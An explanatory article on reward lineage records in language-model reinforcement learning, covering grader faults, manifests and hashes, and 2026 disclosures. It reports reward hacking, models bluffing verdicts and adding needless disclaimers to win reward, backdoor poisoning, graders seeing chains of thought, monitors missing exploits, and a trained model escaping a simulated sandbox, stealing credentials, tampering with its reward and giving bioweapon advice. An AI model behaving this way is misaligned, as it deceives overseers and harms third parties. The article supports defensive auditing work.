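# Reward lineage records: tracing each reinforcement learning reward to its grader version and task

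## How a grader's score becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), mainly to improve reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. The graders are automatic because a large run can produce millions of attempts, too many for people to read.

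Graders, like other software, contain mistakes, and developers may not discover one until they have trained on the resulting scores for weeks. They then need to know which scores were wrong and which changes to the model those scores produced. A *reward lineage record*, stored for each attempt, lets them find out by linking the reward to the attempt that earned it, the task, the exact version of the grader, the version of the model that made the attempt, and the updates that used the reward.

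### One task through the training loop

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the loop in six stages, plus a seventh that is easy to forget. To illustrate them, suppose a task asks for a Python function that reports whether a given year is a leap year. A *task* includes the request and whatever the grader needs to judge the result. Here, the grader needs three tests, which check that the function reports 2024 and 2000 as leap years and 2023 as a non-leap year.

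The training system samples a batch of tasks that includes this one. The model, called the *policy* in this role, then makes several complete attempts at the task, say eight. Each attempt is a *rollout*, which includes all the text the model writes on the way to its answer and any tool calls, and the eight rollouts form a *group*. The policy's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, change throughout the run, so each rollout comes from a particular *policy version*. During generation, the system also stores the probabilities that the policy gave to the tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) for use in the update.

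Next the grader runs the eight programs against the three tests. Five programs pass and score 1; the other three fail and score 0. The *reward* is the number the training algorithm receives after any scores are combined or adjusted. For this task the reward equals the score, but if a developer subtracted a penalty for very long answers, the rewards for those answers would be lower than the grader's scores.

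A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy task every rollout earns it. The algorithm therefore converts each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse the rollout did than a baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the baseline is the group's average reward, here 0.625, so the five passing rollouts have positive advantages and the three failures have negative ones. If all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero and their rewards would not have changed the model.

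The advantages then scale a gradient, which is a calculation of how to change each of the model's weights to make certain tokens more or less probable. This pushes up the probability of tokens from the five passing rollouts and pushes down the probability of tokens from the three failures. An *optimizer step* then changes the weights using the combined result for the whole batch. The last stage, which is easy to forget, is copying the new weights to the separate inference engine that generates rollouts, so that the changed model produces the next batch.

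Suppose that two of the five passing programs check only whether the year divides by four. They are wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year, but no test covers 1900. The optimizer step has made them more likely, along with the three correct programs. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows why the algorithm cannot correct this by itself. GRPO relies on the grader alone to determine which attempts succeeded. It strengthens whatever is more common in successful than in failed attempts at the same prompt, and it does not identify which action caused a success.

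### Kinds of grader

The leap-year grader produces a *verifiable reward*, meaning that a program checks the result, either against a reference answer or by running tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and report that most open reasoning models now rely on this approach. It replaced a learned reward model, a second neural network that developers train on human preferences. A verifiable reward can still be wrong, since "verifiable" describes only how the score is produced.

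Answer-checking code extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the reference. It usually errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker produced 10.4% false negatives (rejections of correct answers) and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Unit tests, which run the submitted code on chosen inputs, tend to accept wrong code, because it passes whenever the tests miss the input on which it breaks. A judge model is a language model that scores a response according to a prompt. Judges often lean toward accepting responses. On MATH-500, one judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

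Many graders mix these ingredients. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a feature, which the company is now retiring, that lets developers combine string comparisons, Python functions and judge models through a formula. Its example averages a fuzzy match on a person's name with an exact match on an email address. For open-ended work, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion of a rubric. A weighted formula then combines the verdicts into one reward. A fault in the judge, its prompt or the weights could shift that reward, and a developer couldn't tell which was at fault from the reward alone.

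### Why a fault can run for weeks

A faulty grader seldom stops a run and instead keeps returning numbers in the expected range. In OpenAI's service, a Python grader that crashes gives a grade of 0, and so does a judge whose output is not a number, so the reward alone cannot distinguish a broken grader from a bad answer. Verma warns that a reward bug "looks exactly like a learning failure from the loss curve". According to OpenAI's reference, the command that let developers test a grader returned the reward along with component scores, execution time and separate flags for several kinds of error. A team that stores only the reward loses this information.

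Excess reward is harder to notice because it looks like progress. Verma trained a search agent on the sum of five rewards, only one of which was for correctness. The training score rose to about 0.50, and only a separate evaluation on questions held out of training showed that the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

A grader's accuracy can drift even if the grader itself doesn't change, because the answers it judges do. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without a reference answer that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They also report a logic checker whose rewards diverged from true performance at about step 250 of training. An audit that found no problems before the run would not have ruled out either failure.

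Developers also revise graders. OpenAI advises them to write a judge's prompt iteratively, adding edge cases as they find them and revising the prompt to handle them. By the time someone notices a fault, the grader in the code repository may no longer be the version that produced the doubtful rewards, and a single run may contain rewards from several versions.

### Honest bugs, exploits and poisoning

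An honest bug is an ordinary programming mistake. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) collects short, realistic examples: a math grader that accepts the first number anywhere in the response, a tool-call checker that ignores duplicate fields, and a code grader that takes printed text as proof that a function works. The math grader accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers that Ray generated to probe such weaknesses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut that to 28. The test cases were adversarial, so these results do not estimate how often the bug would occur in normal training.

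The same bug becomes an exploit when the model learns to trigger it. The model can learn this from repeated rewards alone, without access to the grader's code. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a task in which a model must either declare a program correct or call it buggy and supply a counterexample. The grader can check a "correct" verdict only by running tests, so it rewards that verdict on every buggy program its tests miss, and the model may learn to bluff by declaring buggy programs correct.

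The effect of grading errors on the model depends on their pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the paper's arithmetic experiments, a grader that wrongly accepted responses with the trigger "python" reduced first-attempt accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

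It can be hard to tell a bug from an exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on short Python problems with about three tests each, in groups of eight. The weak tests consistently accepted the same wrong programs. Yet the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps, and the models had produced the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones. An investigator needs dated rewards, together with the programs that earned them, to reach that conclusion.

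An attacker can also poison training. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a robotics paper, describes attacks that train a policy to show a hidden behavior when a trigger appears and to act normally otherwise. One early attack inserted samples containing the trigger and altered the rewards. With verifiable rewards, an attacker may not need to tamper with the grader. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports an attack that poisons only the prompts and has almost no effect on training performance, so it would be hard to notice on the usual dashboards.

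The same kind of record works for all of these cases because, whatever the cause, cleanup starts with finding out which rewards the grader or task produced and where those rewards went. An investigator who suspects poisoning also has to ask who could write to the logs, since someone able to tamper with a grader may be able to tamper with its logs too.

### The lineage record and its two queries

Ordinary practice already includes parts of a lineage record. Verma recommends logging one line per rollout, with the full text, the component rewards, the run and step numbers, and the version of the reward code. Ray's testing tool stores the grader's name and version with every result. A full lineage record also explicitly links each reward to the optimizer steps that used it. A step number can serve as that link in the simplest training loop, but it is unreliable when the trainer makes several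 updates from one batch of rollouts.

The link to the rollout matters just as much. In a language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the grader checked only the last pair in a longer answer, so a fully correct answer received the same reward as one that was right only at the end. A reader could tell them apart only by looking at the stored answers.

A *backward query* traces one reward back to its causes. An engineer who finds the divisible-by-four program with a reward of 1 can look up its record and retrieve the leap-year task, the version of the grader with three tests, and the policy version that wrote the program. A *forward query* traces a grader version to everything it affected: the rewards it issued, the groups they belonged to, the optimizer steps that used those groups, and the *checkpoints* (copies of the weights) saved afterward.

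Forward queries need more complete records than backward queries do. A backward query succeeds if the rollout in question has an entry, but a forward query returns a complete list only if every rollout has one. Missing entries make the list shorter, and nothing in the result shows that rollouts were left out.

### Exposed rewards, changed rewards and affected updates

A forward query usually returns far more rewards than the fault changed. The difference is visible in the leap-year group once the developer corrects the grader by adding a test for 1900.

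| Program in the rollout | Rollouts | Reward from the three tests | Reward with the test for 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leap-year rule | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Divisible by four | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Divisible by four but not by 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Syntax error | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An *exposed reward* is one that the faulty grader computed when the fault could have affected the result. All eight rewards in the group are exposed, because any program for this task might have been wrong about 1900. Rewards for a task with complete tests are not exposed, even if the same software ran those tests. The conditions for exposure can be narrow. Gupta and Joshi mention a math checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, so only rewards for tasks with reference answers that large would be exposed to that fault.

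A *changed reward* is an exposed reward whose value differs from the one the corrected grader gives. This example has two, both for the divisible-by-four program. Finding them requires rescoring the stored rollouts, and the result is only as accurate as the corrected grader. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewards that the weak tests had given to one model family and that a much larger test suite would have withheld, and judged that only 47.57% had gone to verifiably wrong code. A team using the larger suite as its corrected grader would have counted roughly twice as many bad rewards as there were.

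An *affected update* is an optimizer step whose gradient used at least one advantage that a changed reward altered. Step 412 is affected if it trained on the leap-year group. Correcting the two rewards in that group changes the advantage of all eight rollouts, because it lowers the group average from 0.625 to 0.375. The three correct programs go from 0.375 above the average to 0.625 above it, the two divisible-by-four programs go from 0.375 above to 0.375 below, and the three programs that failed both before and after the correction go from 0.625 below to 0.375 below.

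Step 412 changed the weights that every later step started from, and the changed model generated every later rollout. The definition excludes these indirect effects because otherwise the rest of the run would count as affected after a single bad reward, and the term would no longer help anyone decide where to look.

A wrong reward can affect a model without harming it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, although it does not try to establish which errors lead to which outcomes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model scored 72.02% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Zhang's weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained on them finished only 0.20 points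 behind models trained on the larger suite, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

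## What past training faults required investigators to know

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several faults in the reinforcement learning behind models already in use. Neither company has published the format of its training records, so the disclosures don't establish which logs the investigators used. Each published figure does show something the investigators had to find out from the training data, but some important questions still have no public answer.

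Both companies train in *environments*. An environment consists of a family of tasks, the software the model works in, and the grader that scores the result. A rollout is called an "episode" by Anthropic and a "trajectory" in accounts of OpenAI's case.

### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

Current models usually reason through a problem in a written *chain of thought* before answering. Developers monitor this text for signs that a model is cheating or intends harm. Monitoring works less well if a grader also sees the text. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and the grader lowers its score for saying so, training makes that sentence less likely, but the model may still fake results.

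Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chains of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. The code sometimes included preference models, which are learned graders. The error occurred only in office tasks, tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments. It also affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

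To publish these figures, Anthropic needed to know which environments contained the error, which models had trained on them, how many episodes they had supplied, and how many episodes there were in all. Episode counts per environment would have been enough, though they would not show which optimizer steps used the rewards. Anthropic's public account of the error does not identify any optimizer steps.

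The 8% figure is not enough to work out how many scores changed. Reward code that received a chain of thought but compared only the final number with a reference answer would have returned the same score without the chain of thought, while a preference model that read the whole transcript might have returned a different one. An investigator would therefore sort the affected environments by type of grader, count only the rewards that the reasoning could have influenced as exposed, and check those for changes.

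Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% to about 3.8%. Many things differ between one model and the next, so a list of exposed rewards could not explain the rise, but an experimenter could use the list to decide which rewards to leave out of a comparison run.

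By August, Anthropic had traced accidental training on chains of thought to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One forward query may not cover such a fault, because each misconfiguration could have begun on a different date and affected different tasks.

### A second, smaller error in the same model

In February, two months before the risk update, Anthropic had already reported one such error in the system card for Opus 4.6, the technical report released with the model. The error let the chain of thought factor into the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes occurred disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

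The safety research organization Redwood Research treats the two errors as independent in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). A reader of the February system card would have put Opus 4.6's exposure at under 0.01%, although the larger error had already affected that model too. A forward query can only start from a fault that somebody has noticed. When Anthropic found the larger error, it had to re-examine the training of models it had already released, which is possible only if the records are kept after the run ends.

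Redwood Research thinks the smaller error could plausibly have affected behavior, especially because the exposure came near the end of training. An investigator therefore needs to know when in the run each exposed reward occurred, as well as how many there were. Redwood Research also thinks that reading a hundred random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error but would have been unlikely to catch the smaller one.

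Dates also matter for interpreting tests of the model. For the same system card, Anthropic examined whether Opus 4.6 hid information in the wording of its reasoning. It trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrases, which would have erased most hidden information. The two copies solved math problems about equally well. Because the test took a lot of resources, Anthropic used reasoning from a snapshot saved before the end of training, and it expected similar results for the released model. But the test could not have detected effects of exposure after the snapshot, and without step numbers for the exposed rewards, nobody can tell how many came after it.

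Exposure can also pass from one model to another through transcripts. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from previous Claude models, and Redwood Research points out that a later model could partly inherit obscured reasoning from them. A complete list of affected models would include any model trained on an affected model's transcripts, even if the faulty grader never scored that model's own outputs.

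Redwood Research also lists a case in which graders saw the chains of thought of an older model, Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this. The cause was apparently not a software error. An automatic search of old grader inputs would find such a case, but could not classify it as a fault without a statement of what the grader was supposed to see.

### Testing whether the exposure changed any scores

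OpenAI published more evidence than Anthropic about the scores themselves. It built an automatic system to detect training on chains of thought, ran it over past training runs, and found that some graders had received chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's findings. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was a language model that read transcripts, and it had scored 1.5% of the trajectories.

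Scanning past runs requires some record of what the graders received. OpenAI might have stored the complete inputs or kept the code and settings needed to reconstruct them, but it is unclear from the review which it did.

OpenAI then compared graders that could see the chain of thought with blind graders, which could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts, so the comparison detected no effect of seeing the reasoning beyond that of a small change in wording. Redwood Research notes that this comparison is coarse. If two blind graders with different prompts disagree on 3% of trajectories (Redwood's illustrative figure, not a measured rate), the comparison cannot rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

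The review proposes a finer measure, the average difference between the rewards from the two kinds of grader, divided by the standard deviation of rewards over training. Investigators would get the difference by rescoring stored rollouts. They would need the original run for the standard deviation, so a team that kept only the exposed rollouts could not compute the measure.

OpenAI also looked for an effect on the model using a monitorability score, which measures how much a reader can learn about the model's behavior from its chain of thought. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. To check this, OpenAI had to know which stages were affected. It also reran the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on the score, but it did not do a rerun for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A rerun can provide more direct evidence than a comparison of stages,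 but it needs the old starting checkpoint, the old tasks and every other grader as it was at the time.

### Why a small share can still matter

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the exposure probably did little damage. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It is still concerned about rare events in a very large run.

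Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories the model mentions in its chain of thought that it wants power for harmful ends, and that the grader lowers the reward only in those trajectories. By the review's figures, this would happen in about 15 of every million trajectories in the run. (The review gives a number ten times as large, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The comparison of graders would not detect such a small difference, and the monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of the reasoning had not changed. The model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals, and OpenAI would then lose evidence that something was wrong.

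How likely this is depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have included ten trillion tokens. If the grader's access to the reasoning altered 1% of the scores it gave, the altered scores would cover about 1.5 billion tokens. According to the review, even this small fraction of the run plausibly exceeds the amount of reinforcement learning in almost all research on how quickly training damages monitorability.

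OpenAI responded with experiments on how much pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any released model's training did, and various amounts of training did not change the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties but doubts that the result carries over to rare mentions of bad intentions, since training may change different properties at different speeds. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed such mentions.

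Records could resolve part of the disagreement. Nobody has shown that the model ever mentioned such goals, and according to the review, OpenAI's staff may already have read enough trajectories to rule this out. With the text of the exposed rollouts and their original scores, an investigator could search for such mentions and see whether the grader had marked them down, which would be impossible with percentages alone.

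### Rolling back three days of training

In the chain-of-thought cases, investigators started from a known fault in what graders could see. In February 2026, Anthropic instead noticed strange behavior during the training of Mythos Preview and had to find the cause. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning reward intended for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

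The company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behavior, and changed the environments so that the model would not learn it again.

The notes to the reviewer had spread from environments whose prompts included a reviewer to environments whose prompts did not. If an engineer found such a note in an ordinary coding task, a backward query would retrieve that task and its grader, and the engineer might find nothing wrong with either. To locate the source, the engineer would have to search rollouts from all tasks for similar notes and see where they first became common or began to earn above-average rewards. The disclaimers would be easier to trace if the team had logged the honesty reward separately from the total reward.

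The choice of checkpoint depends on the same search. Returning to a checkpoint saved too late leaves the habit in the weights, while going back too far discards more sound training than necessary. Anthropic has not said how it established when the behavior began, how many rewards had reinforced it, or whether a corrected grader would have scored those rollouts differently.

A rollback also makes step numbers ambiguous. If a run reaches step 5,400, returns to the checkpoint from step 5,000 and continues counting from there, it will have two versions of step 5,001. Only the later version contributes to the final model. A search by run name and step number returns rewards from both, so an investigator has to know which branch of the run each reward belongs to.

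### Freezing and re-certifying the environments

Anthropic checked its environments automatically before and during training, but by the spring it was producing new ones faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and its review process, and introduced a common specification for rewards and environments. Every repaired environment had to pass review again before it could enter another training run.

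During the freeze the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and *reward hacking*, its term for earning reward through exploits. Those environments may have supplied a much larger or smaller share of the rewards. Under GRPO, a broken task that every rollout fails does not change the model, but a task that the model can pass only by cheating makes cheating more likely. Anthropic believes that tasks that invite or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

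Human reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags on some flawed environments as false positives, so those environments remained in training. An investigator who reopens such a case needs the dates of the flag, the dismissal and the repair, and every reward the environment issued between the flag and the repair. The new certificates are useful evidence only if they identify the exact version that passed, since a later edit can introduce another fault.

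The automatic monitors also miss some exploits. When Anthropic tested its training monitors on a varied set of realistic exploits, they detected about 90% of the exploits often enough to rate them as severe. They did not reliably detect a model that completed only the graded part of a task, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a judge accepted it. They missed another exploit because the prompt described it as permissible. Anthropic sometimes includes such permission, called an inoculation prompt, to keep a bad habit in one environment from spreading to others. An investigator therefore needs both the model's actions and the prompt it received to classify a rollout.

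### Training a model on 80 exploitable environments

To find out what exploited rewards can do to a model, Anthropic trained a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 of its own environments. It chose environments that a model had exploited in at least one real training run or that reviewers had found exploitable. A weakness that reviewers find may never have earned any model a reward. To select environments by what happened in real runs, Anthropic had to keep the monitors' findings and know which environments they concerned.

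The researchers then gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks, some based on that summer's incidents in which AI agents had attacked real systems during evaluations. Another language model simulated every tool call's results, so nothing real was at risk. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) report that the model broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials, and attacked internal and third-party systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's systems after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader.

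The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack in these simulations, so the added training is a plausible cause. But Qi and colleagues trained only on environments with known weaknesses, whereas an ordinary run mixes these with many sound ones. The experiment therefore does not establish how many rewards a model can earn through exploits in an ordinary run before it behaves this way. An estimate for a real run would require a count of the rewards earned through exploits and a record of how they were spread over the run. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of misalignment or of the summer's incidents.

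The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or no misaligned way to get a high reward. According to Qi and colleagues, this makes it very hard to tell from ordinary behavioral tests that anything is wrong with the model. Anthropic later acknowledged a similar gap in its own safeguards, because its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents did. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a grading fault just because the finished model passes its tests. The number and kind of exploited rewards provide separate evidence about what training may have taught the model.

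### The queries a lineage record must answer

These cases call for records that can answer the following queries:

1. Which environments and tasks could the fault act on, and during which parts of the run?
2. Which grader version produced a given reward, what input did the grader actually receive, and what input was it supposed to receive?
3. How many rewards did the fault expose, both as a share of the run and in absolute numbers of rollouts and tokens?
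4. Which exposed rewards would a corrected grader change, and how large are the changes compared with the normal spread of rewards?
5. Which optimizer steps used the changed rewards, and were those steps concentrated early or late in the run?
6. Where in the run did a suspicious behavior first appear, on which tasks did it earn reward, and what did those prompts permit?
7. Which is the last usable checkpoint from before the fault took effect or the model learned the behavior?
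8. After a rollback, which rewards belong to the branch that led to the final model, and which belong to the abandoned one?
9. Which models continued from affected weights, and which learned from an affected model's transcripts?
10. When did a monitor or reviewer flag an environment, what did reviewers decide, and which rewards did it issue before someone repaired or removed it?
11. Which exact version of an environment did reviewers certify, and did the training run use that version?
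12. Are the starting checkpoint, tasks and graders still available for a comparison run?
13. For which rollouts is any of this information missing?

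## How to identify the exact grader and task behind a reward

A label such as "leap-year grader, version 2" rarely identifies everything that produced a reward. The label can stay the same when a colleague edits a test, a provider updates the model behind a judge, or a rebuild installs a newer library. If the lineage record contains only the label, a forward query returns rewards from before and after the change with no way to separate them.

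### Everything that can alter a score

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the tests behind published results for coding agents in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*. They point out that, besides the tests, a verdict depends on the container image (the packaged operating system, tools and libraries in which the tests run), how missing libraries are found, network access, and the limits on processor, memory and time. If a judge model is used, the verdict also depends on its prompt, weights and settings.

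| Part | How it can change under the same label |
|---|---|
| Grader code | Someone edits a file and forgets to raise the version number |
| Libraries | An install command without exact versions picks up a new release |
| Container image | Someone rebuilds the image and reuses its old tag |
| Judge prompt | Someone edits it in a dashboard outside the code repository |
| Judge weights | The provider attaches the same model name to a new version |
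| Judge sampling settings | The configuration omits a setting and the provider changes its default |
| Answer parser | A maintainer loosens the pattern that finds the final answer |
| Reference answers and hidden tests | The dataset's maintainers correct an entry without renaming the dataset |
| Time, memory and network limits | An administrator moves grading to more restricted machines |
| Component weights | A developer changes one number in a launch script |
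| Later adjustments, such as a length penalty | The trainer's settings change while the grader stays the same |

Sampling settings belong on the list because they can affect a judge's scores. Temperature, for example, controls how randomly a judge chooses its words. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score the same 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1. Other settings are easy to leave out. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) left the reasoning setting unspecified for all but two of its judges, so the provider's default applied. If a provider changed that default, the team's own files would stay the same. The paper also raised the output limit from 1,024 tokens to at least 8,192 for judges that reason at length,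 because such a judge can run out of room before it gives a score.

The parser that extracts a verdict from a judge's reply can matter as much as the judge. In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not parse about 24% of one judge's verdicts, and later switched to a reply format that the judging service enforced. Verma lists the answer extractor among the first things to check when an evaluation can't be reproduced. In an example from Osmosis' *Grader*, part of the documentation for a platform that trains agents, a judge is told to return a number from 0 to 1, and any score outside that range is raised or lowered to the nearest limit. If the judge mistakenly used a ten-point scale, a poor answer scored 2 and an excellent one scored 9 would both earn a reward of 1.

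The same documentation contains a grader configuration named "my-grader" with a similarity threshold of 0.8. A developer could change the threshold to 0.7 and keep the name. Saving the training run's configuration file wouldn't preserve the old value, because the threshold is in the Python code and Osmosis's training files do not currently set grader options directly.

A dataset's name is also unreliable, because two scores under the same name can come from different tasks and different software. For example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* presents results on a set of 500 programming tasks, but Epoch runs only the 484 it has validated on its own infrastructure, and it substantially upgraded the software around the model in February 2026.

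### Faults in a task's own tests

Many grading faults are in the tests for a single task, so a version number for the shared grading software would not reveal them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives detailed evidence from a February audit. Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check whether the model's code change fixed the bug.

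OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious problems in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected correct solutions. One task was to make better use of Python's type hints in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed immediately.

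In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. The roughly 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, and the audit did not examine the tasks OpenAI did not pick. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, not a training set, so the audit does not show that any model learned from the faulty verdicts. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes tasks of this kind as a major source of synthetic training data for coding and warns that wrong verdicts directly corrupt training.

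In the audit, GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests required a parameter the task didn't mention, `edit_only`. Its chain of thought showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. In training, those tests would have rewarded the model for remembering the original fix.

These faults remained even though three experts had independently checked each of the 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI chose the 500. In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. A training team should expect to find faulty tests after training has begun, so each task needs an identifier that changes whenever its tests do.

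### Version numbers, commits and content hashes

A hand-written version number is one of three kinds of identifier that developers commonly use. It is easy to read and shows which version came first, but it changes only when someone remembers to change it.

A commit identifier refers to a saved state of a source-code repository. Readers can use it to look up the author, the date and usually the reason for a change. It does not cover uncommitted edits or anything outside the repository, such as judge weights or a downloaded dataset. It also changes too often to identify a grader version, because even correcting a typo in the documentation produces a new identifier for a grader that works exactly as before.

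A *content hash* is a short value computed from the bytes of a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, any edit in practice gives a different one, so nobody has to remember to update it. The hash doesn't show what changed or why, and it changes even if someone only adds a comment to the code. It therefore makes sense to use the content hash as the identifier and record the version number and commit beside it as descriptions.

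Ding and colleagues found that commit records were not enough to reproduce every verdict when they repeated 1,929 evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own code. The original system had removed each patch's edits to test files before grading it. They discovered this by comparing file sizes and checksums. Regrading the old logs would not have revealed it, because that procedure never applies the patch. Some verdicts still differed even after they matched the patches and commits.

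### Building a manifest

A grader has many parts, so it needs one hash that covers them all and a list that shows what the hash covers. That list is a *manifest*. A developer can build one as follows:

1. Give every part that can alter the score a fixed name, such as `run_tests.py` or `judge_prompt.txt`.
2. Hash the bytes of each part. For settings, first write every value to a file in a fixed order, including values left at their defaults.
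3. Write one line for each part, containing its name and hash, and sort the lines by name.
4. Hash the sorted list. The result identifies the complete set.
5. Store the manifest and the parts once under that hash, and cite only the hash in each lineage record.

Sorting matters because computers do not always list files in the same order, and a different order would produce a different hash for identical parts. The list also needs file names because, without them, swapping the contents of two files would leave the sorted list unchanged, even if one held the reference answers and the other held examples of wrong answers. The developer should leave out timestamps and log files, which would give almost every rollout its own manifest. The parts themselves have to be in storage because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash.

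It helps to make separate manifests for the grader and the task. The grader's manifest covers what many tasks share, and the task's manifest covers its prompt, files, starting state, and reference answer or tests. Suppose the leap-year task keeps its three tests in one file, and a developer adds a test for the year 1900. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Item | Before the change | After the change |
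|---|---|---|
| `run_tests.py` (grader code) | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Exact versions of all libraries | c410 | c410 |
| Container image | 77be | 77be |
| Limits, weights and penalties | 09d2 | 09d2 |
| **Hash of the grader manifest** | **a61c** | **a61c** |
| `prompt.txt` | e853 | e853 |
| `test_leap_year.py` | 1b07 | 94fd |
| **Hash of the task manifest** | **5d20** | **c8e6** |

The new test changes the hash of its own file and therefore the task hash, but the hashes of the grader code and grader manifest stay the same. A forward query for task hash 5d20 returns every reward that the three old tests produced, but none from the thousands of other tasks that use the same `run_tests.py`. If the bug were in `run_tests.py` instead, the investigator would search for grader hash a61c.

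It is also useful to search for the hash of a single part. If developers changed the length penalty four times while `run_tests.py` contained a bug, the faulty code would appear in five grader manifests, and an investigator could find them all by searching for its hash, 3f9a. The record should also keep the readable task name, so that someone can find other versions of the leap-year task without knowing their hashes.

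This arrangement also saves storage, since a million rollouts can share one manifest. The repeated identifiers still take up space, and a later section covers how the amount depends on the level of detail a team keeps.

### When the configured grader is not the one that ran

The grader named in a training configuration may not be the one that produces the rewards. Osmosis' *HarborBackend Task and Dataset Execution* describes how this can happen when Osmosis uses Harbor, a framework that runs agents and their tests in containers. If a task's folder contains a script called `tests/test.sh`, Harbor runs that script instead of the grader the developer configured.

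Adding a `test.sh` file to a task's folder silently replaces that task's grader, so two tasks in the same run can use different graders under identical settings. The lineage record should therefore include the hash of the script or program that actually wrote the reward, even if the configuration names a different one.

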